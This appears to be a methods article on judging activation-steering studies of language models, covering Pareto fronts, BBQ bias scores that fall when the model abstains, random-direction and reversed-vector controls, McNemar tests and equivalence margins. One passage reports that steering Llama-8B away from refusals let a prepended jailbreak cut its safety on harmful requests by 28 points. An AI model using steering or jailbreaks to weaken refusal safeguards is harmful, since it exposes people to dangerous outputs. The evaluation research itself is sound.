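The no-op dominates AUSteer, which is worse in every column. It doesn't dominate the random direction, whose gain of 0.001 is higher, though surely noise. No other method in the full set of 24 dominates the random direction either, since none matches it on both kinds of loss. The random direction is therefore on the Pareto front of these three measures, even though it has no connection to the concept.

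Yang and colleagues found that, on both models they tested, no activation steering method beat the written prompt on concept expression without doing more damage, which they measured as an average of 11 side-effect measures. They left out zero-strength points when they made this comparison. The omission doesn't affect the result, because an unsteered model can't express the concept more than a prompted one, but it would matter for listing which methods are on the Pareto front.

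At its chosen strength, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.20 and 1.30 points on the two models, with average damage of 11 and 12 per cent of the measures' ranges. The prompt has smaller side effects, but A-PSR expresses the concept more strongly and has the higher harmonic mean. Someone who needs the strongest effect might accept the extra damage.

The result hardly depends on weighting the 11 measures equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, with every set equally likely, and no alternative dominated the prompt in 99.8 per cent of draws on the smaller model and 99.9 per cent on the larger. When they drew weights that put most of the emphasis on a few measures, those figures fell to 88.6 and 92.1 per cent.

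The average over many side effects can still be small when one of them is serious. If steering destroyed performance on one of the 11 measures and left the others unchanged, the average damage would be only 9 per cent. Goyal and Daumé give a milder real example from steering meant to stop Llama-8B refusing harmless requests. An averaged-difference vector changed scores on two capability tests by −7 and +5 points and lowered safety on plainly harmful requests by 4 points. When a jailbreak (text designed to defeat the model's safeguards) was added before those requests, safety fell by 28 points, from 55 to 27 per cent. The average of the four changes is a loss of 8.5 points.

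### When a bias score falls because the model stops answering

Two of the 11 measures come from BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes. An item might mention a grandmother and her son and ask about their memory. The model can choose either person or say that the answer can't be determined. In ambiguous items the text doesn't settle the question, so "can't be determined" is correct. Disambiguated items give enough information to choose a person.

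BBQ's score for ambiguous items depends on how often the model picks a person at all. If a is the share of items on which it does, and p is the share of those choices that fit the stereotype, then

ambiguous score = a × (2p − 1)

A model that names someone in 90 per cent of items and follows the stereotype in 70 per cent of those choices (p = 0.7) scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If steering halves the answer rate and leaves p unchanged, the score drops to 0.18. A model that never names anyone scores zero, which is the ideal result. The score for disambiguated items is 2p − 1, which excludes "can't be determined" answers.

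*Beyond Bias Scores* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by removing a stereotype direction from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. Across 28,824 items, the ambiguous score fell in all 11 categories, by an average of 0.143. The disambiguated score fell in eight categories, and its average over all 11 fell by 0.020. The answer rate on ambiguous items fell in every category. In the table, the preference column is the ambiguous score divided by the answer rate, which gives 2p − 1.

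| Category | Answer rate | Ambiguous score | Preference when answering | Disambiguated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.845 → 0.485 | 0.075 → 0.072 | 0.09 → 0.15 | 0.017 → 0.075 |
| Age | 0.979 → 0.652 | 0.344 → 0.101 | 0.35 → 0.15 | 0.007 → 0.027 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.892 → 0.542 | 0.373 → 0.020 | 0.42 → 0.04 | 0.065 → 0.019 |
| Physical appearance | 0.915 → 0.815 | 0.420 → 0.071 | 0.46 → 0.09 | 0.066 → −0.005 |

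Religion is the clearest failure. The model's choices became more stereotyped on both kinds of item, but it chose so much less often that the ambiguous score still fell slightly. Physical appearance is close to the opposite, because the answer rate fell a little and preference fell a lot.

With each category's preference held at its original level, the lower answer rate accounts for only about 29 per cent of the total fall in the ambiguous score. The rest comes from less stereotyped choices, although some of this shift may arise because the model was answering a different selection of items. Across 99 combinations of settings, Li and colleagues found that the answer rate accounted for a median of 4 per cent of the change in how often the model chose the stereotype. It accounted for more than half of the change in 17 per cent of combinations, and for more than the whole change in 11 per cent.

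Even the count of eight falls overstates the improvement. A score below zero means the model leans against the stereotype, so a falling score can move away from zero. That happened in four of the eight categories, including nationality, where the disambiguated score fell from −0.013 to −0.040. Only four of the 11 categories ended up closer to zero on disambiguated items.

Choosing "can't be determined" is correct on ambiguous items but wrong on disambiguated ones. In the age category, steering raised the share of these answers from 2.1 to 34.8 per cent on ambiguous items and from zero to 9.4 per cent on disambiguated ones. Accuracy on the disambiguated items fell from 65.4 to 47.5 per cent.

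In a separate check on six categories, 312 of 1,500 disambiguated answers switched to "can't be determined". Of those switches, 290 were in religion and gender identity, although Li and colleagues describe the model as abstaining almost uniformly.

A sentence in the prompt can have much the same effect as steering. When Li and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to abstain, without steering it, its "can't be determined" rate on ambiguous age items rose from 2.1 to 23.4 per cent, and the share of stereotyped answers fell from 52.1 to 32.4 per cent. The pattern didn't hold on Llama-3.2-3B, where the answer rate barely changed in five of six categories and steering lowered the disambiguated score in all six. Li and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the answer rate with both scores and their absolute sizes.

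They also designed a direction meant to change the model's preference without changing how often it answers. On held-out questions, it moved the "can't be determined" rate by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for the usual direction, which they describe as a 14-fold reduction in distortion. Because a direction that did nothing would cause no distortion at all, the evidence that the new direction is useful is its effect on preference. That effect was four times that of the usual direction, but still only 1.6 percentage points.

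## Baselines and statistics that expose an inert intervention

If accuracy doesn't change, steering may have done nothing, or it may have changed hundreds of answers and corrected as many as it broke. A small gain can come from the chosen vector, from a general push toward one answer, or from luck. Readers can tell these explanations apart if researchers run a few comparisons on the same questions.

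| Comparison | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Unchanged model, run twice through the steering code | Changes caused by sampling, prompt formatting or scoring |
| The same answer to every question | Gains that come from the class mix |
| A constant push toward one answer | Gains from a general lean toward that answer |
| Random directions at matched strength | Gains that any disturbance would produce |
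| The reversed direction | Effects that don't depend on the vector's sign |
| A plain prompt | Gains that an instruction would deliver as well |
| A positive control | Broken code, or steering too weak to reach the model |

The first comparison should run the same steering code with the steering strength set to zero, because a separate script may format prompts or read answers differently. The positive control is a vector with a well-established effect, such as making a model refuse requests. If that vector also does nothing, a null result for the new vector is weak evidence that the new vector has no effect.

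### Pushes toward a letter

On multiple-choice questions, steering can raise accuracy by making the model favour one letter. In *Less is Enough* (2026), Li, Wu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about sycophancy and survival instinct, each with options A and B. They scored the answers in the usual way, then swapped the options and gave credit only if the model was right in both orders. As they increased the steering strength, the usual score rose strongly, but the stricter score rose more slowly. They attribute part of the apparent gain to the model's preference for option A.

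Suppose A is correct for 70 of 100 questions and steering makes the model always choose A. The model's ordinary accuracy is 70 per cent, but its accuracy under the stricter rule is zero. Random guessing would score 25 per cent under that rule instead of 50, so the steered model's score needs to be compared with the unsteered model's score under the same rule.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from questions in which A, B and C stood for taboo, normal and expected behaviour. They then reassigned the letters while keeping the vectors fixed. For each assignment, they measured the shift toward the intended meaning and the shift toward the letter that had originally carried that meaning. They measured both as changes in log-likelihood across four models, after subtracting the effect of random directions.

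| What A, B and C stand for | Shift toward the original letter | Shift toward the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Across the six assignments, each letter stands for each meaning equally often, so a push that only favoured particular letters would average zero in the last column. The actual average is 1.0, about a fifth of the original 4.63. The relative influence of letter and meaning differs between datasets, and on one set of social judgements the effect depended more on the meaning than on the letter. Subtracting the random directions did not remove the letter effect, so a random-direction control can't replace relabelling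 the options.

### How much of an effect belongs to the chosen direction

Random directions can change scores a lot, as in the SAKIKO audit. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares steering vectors for reading chest X-rays with 20 random vectors at the same layer and scale. On the model CheXOne, the vectors built from pneumonia text, answer bias and images all scored within or near the random range. On another model, MedGemma, the pneumonia-text vector clearly beat the random ones.

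Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) therefore scaled each vector until it shifted the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by the same amount, a KL divergence of about 0.1. They set these strengths without looking at the behaviour scores.

The main test used a vector to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. The table shows how far different directions moved the behaviour score, which is a difference in logits between two answers. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

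| Direction | Similarity to the chosen vector | Shift in score | Share of the chosen vector's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen vector | 1 | 4.23 | 100% |
| Closely related directions | about 0.69 | 3.84 | 91% |
| Loosely related directions | about 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
| Random directions, average of 320 | about 0 | 1.12 | 26% |
| Reversed vector | −1 | −3.90 | −92% |

None of the 320 random directions matched the chosen vector's effect. On average they produced about a quarter of it, so roughly three quarters of the effect depends on the direction. Reversing the vector reversed the effect, so the vector was not just causing a general disturbance. But loosely related directions achieved 73 per cent of the effect, so beating random directions doesn't show that researchers have found the one direction that controls sycophancy. The similarity profile covers one behaviour at one layer of one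 model, and Luo and colleagues calculated it after seeing the main results.

Luo and colleagues also tried a tougher control, rebuilding the vector from the same training pairs after randomly swapping which answer in each pair was labeled good. Four of the 320 rebuilt vectors beat the original, enough for it to fail the threshold they had set in advance. All four had a similarity above 0.80 to the original. The answers in each pair differ mostly along one line, so the rebuilt vectors often still point along it, and rescaling restores their strength. Failing this control is therefore weak evidence against the original vector. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the similarities alongside the test.

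A shift in score also doesn't guarantee better answers. On new questions, the score moved as intended in one of three models, but accuracy didn't pass the same kind of test in any of them. Luo and colleagues then tested two models on 64 facts, with one user who was wrong about each fact and another who was right. Under both scoring methods, steering raised both models' scores for correcting the wrong user. In three of the four combinations of model and scoring method, it also lowered the score when the user was right, as would happen if the models disagreed with users more often. In the fourth, the score for correcting wrong users rose, but the number of correct answers to them fell from 51 to 50.

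### A medical study with almost no net change

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's errors on 1,273 medical exam questions. The main target was what Liu calls overthinking, where the model answers a question correctly in at least six of ten attempts but gets it wrong in others after long reasoning. A classifier distinguished these errors from others with 71.6 per cent accuracy, but always guessing "other" would have scored 66.7 per cent.

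The table shows five of the interventions. The last is a small trained network that adjusts the activations differently for each input. Its two rates are calculated from Liu's counts. The p-values come from McNemar's test, which compares the number of fixes with the number of breaks.

| Intervention | Fix rate | Break rate | Accuracy change (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector chosen to match the type of error | 32.0% | 17.4% | −0.2 | 0.953 |
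| One shared vector for every question | 28.2% | 33.7% | −12.1 | < 0.001 |
| Overthinking vector, strength 1.5 | 36.0% | 15.8% | +1.5 | 0.296 |
| Overthinking vector, strength 3.0 | 33.7% | 22.4% | −3.8 | 0.010 |
| Small trained network | 33% | 12% | +2.8 | 0.025 |

The rates in the first row imply about 142 fixes and 144 breaks. About 286 answers therefore changed between right and wrong, although the result looks like a no-op if we measure only accuracy.

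Sampling may have caused many of those changes. Liu sampled the model's answers with a little randomness, and the unsteered model's accuracy ranged from 64.0 to 67.4 per cent between runs, so at least 43 answers must have switched between right and wrong from the best unsteered run to the worst. Even if the most likely token had a 99.9 per cent probability at every step, a 600-token answer would have about a 45 per cent chance of departing from it at least once. Liu describes the sampling as nearly deterministic because that probability is typically above 99.9 per cent.

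This randomness also affects informedness. If two runs of the same unsteered model disagreed on 286 questions, we would expect 143 fixes and 143 breaks. With about 444 wrong and 829 right answers at baseline, the fix rate would be 32 per cent and the break rate 17 per cent, giving an informedness of 15 points without any steering. The vector in the first row scores 14.6. Liu doesn't report the fixes and breaks between two unsteered runs, so we can't tell how much of that score is due to chance.

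The evidence is better that some of the interventions had a real effect. Liu re-ran three conditions and found that 38 to 56 per cent of answers changed. The trained network changed only 25 per cent under the same sampling settings, so sampling alone probably doesn't explain the higher figures. The answers also shifted toward one option. But two of the re-runs had 2 to 3.6 times as many breaks as fixes, so the re-runs are poor examples of large changes that cancel.

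For a positive control, Liu used the same code to steer the model toward or away from refusing 50 borderline requests. The model refused four without steering and nine at the best setting toward refusal. Steering away from refusal made little difference. Seven requests drew more refusals when Liu steered toward refusal than away from it, and none drew fewer (one-sided p = 0.008). The control shows that the code can change the model's behaviour, but it used later layers and mostly higher strengths than the medical steering did, so the medical vectors may still have been too weak.

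The random-direction control is narrower still. On 300 questions, removing ten random directions from the activations raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points, while removing the overthinking direction lowered it by 3.9. The overthinking result was worse than all ten, but by the counting method that Li and Li used for SAKIKO, ten draws can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. Liu reports p < 0.02, which must depend on an assumption about how random results are distributed. The control also tests only removing a direction, and Liu reports no random directions for the main experiments, which added vectors.

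### McNemar's test on fixes and breaks

McNemar's test uses only the questions whose answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If an intervention has no net effect, each change is equally likely to be a fix or a break. The p-value is the chance, in that case, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

For intervention B in the running example, with two fixes and no breaks, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5. For C, with 40 fixes and 45 breaks, it is 0.66. Neither result is statistically significant, although C changed 85 answers and B changed only two. The p-value alone doesn't show whether an intervention changed few answers or changed many with fixes and breaks that nearly cancelled out, so a paper needs to report both counts with it.

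On the balanced version of the example, where the baseline gets 500 answers right and 500 wrong, C fixes 200 and breaks 25, which gives a p-value far below 0.001. B fixes ten and breaks none. Its p-value of 0.002 is strong evidence that it does something, but it corrects only 2 per cent of the errors. An intervention that breaks nothing needs at least six fixes to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

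### Intervals and claims of no harm

A small test can miss real damage, so a high p-value doesn't prove that steering is harmless. An equivalence test requires evidence that any change is too small to matter. Researchers first set a margin, the largest change they would accept, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. At the usual 5 per cent level, the whole 90 per cent confidence interval must lie inside the margin.

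With F fixes and B breaks among N questions, the standard error of the accuracy change is

√(F + B − (F − B)²/N) / N

For the first row of Liu's results, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, and the 90 per cent interval runs from −2.4 to +2.0. The result passes the equivalence test because this interval lies within the margin Liu had set of 2.5 points, half of what would count as an important difference. For six later interventions, which used one or more directions at a time, Liu widened the margin to 3 points and described them all as equivalent to no change, but only four passed. Of the other two, one gained 1.8 points and the other lost 0.8, with a p-value of 0.051.

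Intervention C's 90 per cent interval runs from −2.0 to +1.0 points, so it would also pass with a margin of 2.5. Passing shows that C's net effect on accuracy is small, but it doesn't rule out C turning correct answers into wrong ones. Readers also need an interval for the break rate, which for C runs from 3.8 to 6.6 per cent. A no-op passes an equivalence test at any margin, so a claim of no harm is useful only alongside evidence that the intervention does some good.

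Tighter margins require more questions. If steering changes 8.5 per cent of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, as C does, narrowing the 90 per cent interval to one percentage point either side takes about 2,300 questions. At 22.5 per cent, the rate in Liu's first row, it takes about 6,100.

### Choosing and reporting the strength

As with CAA on the clinical records, picking the best of many settings on the test questions can make luck look like a gain. Liu tested 29 configurations on Llama. If none had any effect and their results were independent, the best would still have an expected gain of about 2.7 points. The true figure is probably lower because the configurations shared questions and often used related vectors, but it still makes the trained network's gain of 2.8 points look less impressive. Liu counts the network as a separate family of tests and applies no correction.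 Counting it as the thirtieth configuration would lower the significance threshold to about 0.002, and its p-value was 0.025.

The shared questions also weaken Liu's strongest statistical claim. According to the paper, if steering changed accuracy by 2.5 points or more, the chance of measuring a change near zero in every configuration would be below one in 10¹⁵. That calculation wrongly treats the 29 results as independent.

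*FaithSteer-BENCH* avoids this problem by choosing each method's strength on separate calibration questions and keeping it fixed for all later tests. When several strengths do about equally well, it picks one where performance is stable across nearby strengths rather than an isolated peak. This protects against settings that score well by luck, but testing only one strength doesn't show how a method behaves at others.

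Testing a steering vector across a range of strengths is more informative than testing it at one. Liu's overthinking vector raised the score by 1.5 points at a strength of 1.5 and lowered it by 3.8 at 3.0, so either result alone would be misleading. A strength curve can also help explain why an intervention has almost no effect. If fixes rise well ahead of breaks as the strength increases, the original setting was probably too weak. If breaks rise first, the vector probably has little to do with the errors. If nothing changes even at high strength, the code may not be applying the vector to the model. The curve should include zero strength and show fixes and breaks separately.

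### What the controls cost, and which ones researchers leave out

Researchers can compute McNemar's test, confidence intervals and the score for a constant answer from the before-and-after answers they already have. But swapping two options doubles the number of runs, and relabelling three options in every possible way multiplies it by six.

Testing random directions takes the most compute time. Liu's full test took about four hours per configuration on A10G graphics processors. At that rate, nineteen random directions, the fewest that can give a p-value of 0.05, would take about 76 hours, or 18 hours on a sample of 300 questions. Luo and colleagues ran 962 directions for each model in several of their tests. They had first used 100 for each type of control, but found that 100 was too few to ever meet their strict threshold after correcting for testing three types.

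A hospital deciding whether to switch on an intervention needs only the unchanged model, a plain prompt, and the fixes and breaks. Researchers who claim to have found the direction that represents a disease or a behaviour also need to know whether a random direction would have worked as well, which justifies the extra computing.

There seems to be no survey of how often steering papers include these controls, so the evidence comes from individual studies. Luo and colleagues describe random directions as the standard evidence that an effect comes from the chosen vector. Yet the main accuracy table in *FaithSteer-BENCH* compares four steering methods with the unsteered model and includes no random directions. Its accuracies differ by multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 questions per test, so a rise from 0.52 to 0.56 would be a net gain of two correct answers. Im and Li's comparison and the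 main results of *AxBench* omit even the unsteered model.

Researchers can plan a control and then not use it when they draw conclusions. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) lists its own errors. The registered plan required steering to change behaviour by at least 25 points and to beat random directions of the same length, but the researchers checked only the size of the change. When they later subtracted the random-direction results from their main estimates, three of eight conclusions changed in some respect.

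The table of fixes and breaks is the easiest omission to repair. A second unsteered run requires only one more test, and Liu's results show that it can matter a great deal.

### A completed report for the running example

Suppose that in the running example the correct answer is "yes" to 300 questions and "no" to 700, and that the unsteered model gives the same answers on every run. B and C each use a detector to decide when to intervene. B's detector fires on five answers, three of which are correct, and C's fires on 300, of which 225 are correct.

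| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer "yes"** | | | |
| Right to right | 240 | 240 | 225 |
| Right to wrong | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong to right | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| Wrong to wrong | 60 | 58 | 30 |
| **Correct answer "no"** | | | |
| Right to right | 660 | 660 | 630 |
| Right to wrong | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong to right | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong to wrong | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| **All questions** | | | |
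| Flip rate | 0% | 0.2% | 8.5% |
| Fix rate (95% interval) | 0% | 2% (0.6 to 7.0) | 40% (31 to 50) |
| Break rate (95% interval) | 0% | 0% (0 to 0.4) | 5% (3.8 to 6.6) |
| Net gain | 0 | +2 | −5 |
| McNemar p-value | none | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Fix rate minus break rate | 0 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Exposed right answers | 0 | 3 | 225 |
| Exposed break rate | undefined | 0% (upper bound 63%) | 20% |

The next table compares C with its controls. The random and reversed vectors use C's detector and strength, and the constant push changes as many answers as C does. The last column is the change in the informedness of the model's answers.

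| Run | Fixes | Breaks | Net gain | Fix rate minus break rate | Change in informedness of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 45 | −5 | +0.35 | +0.02 |
| Second unsteered run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "no" | 40 | 240 | −200 | +0.13 | −0.74 |
| Constant push toward "yes" | 25 | 60 | −35 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Random directions, average of 19 | 12 | 48 | −36 | +0.07 | −0.06 |
| C reversed | 9 | 110 | −101 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
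| Plain prompt | 22 | 12 | +10 | +0.21 | +0.03 |

Suppose that, as a positive control, we add a vector meant to make the model reply in French, using the same layer and strength as C, and 47 of 50 replies switch to French.

C is not inert. It changes the same number of answers as the constant push but fixes more errors, and it fixes more than three times as many errors as the average random direction. But it also turns a fifth of the right answers it acts on into wrong ones, and a plain prompt gives a better net result. The prompt is the better choice for use today, while a researcher might try to improve C's detector.

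These figures still leave B ambiguous. It fixed both of the wrong answers it touched, but it touched only three right ones. Showing that its exposed break rate is below 5 per cent would require 59 touched right answers with none broken. At three per 1,000 questions, that would mean testing B on nearly 20,000 questions or making its detector fire more often.
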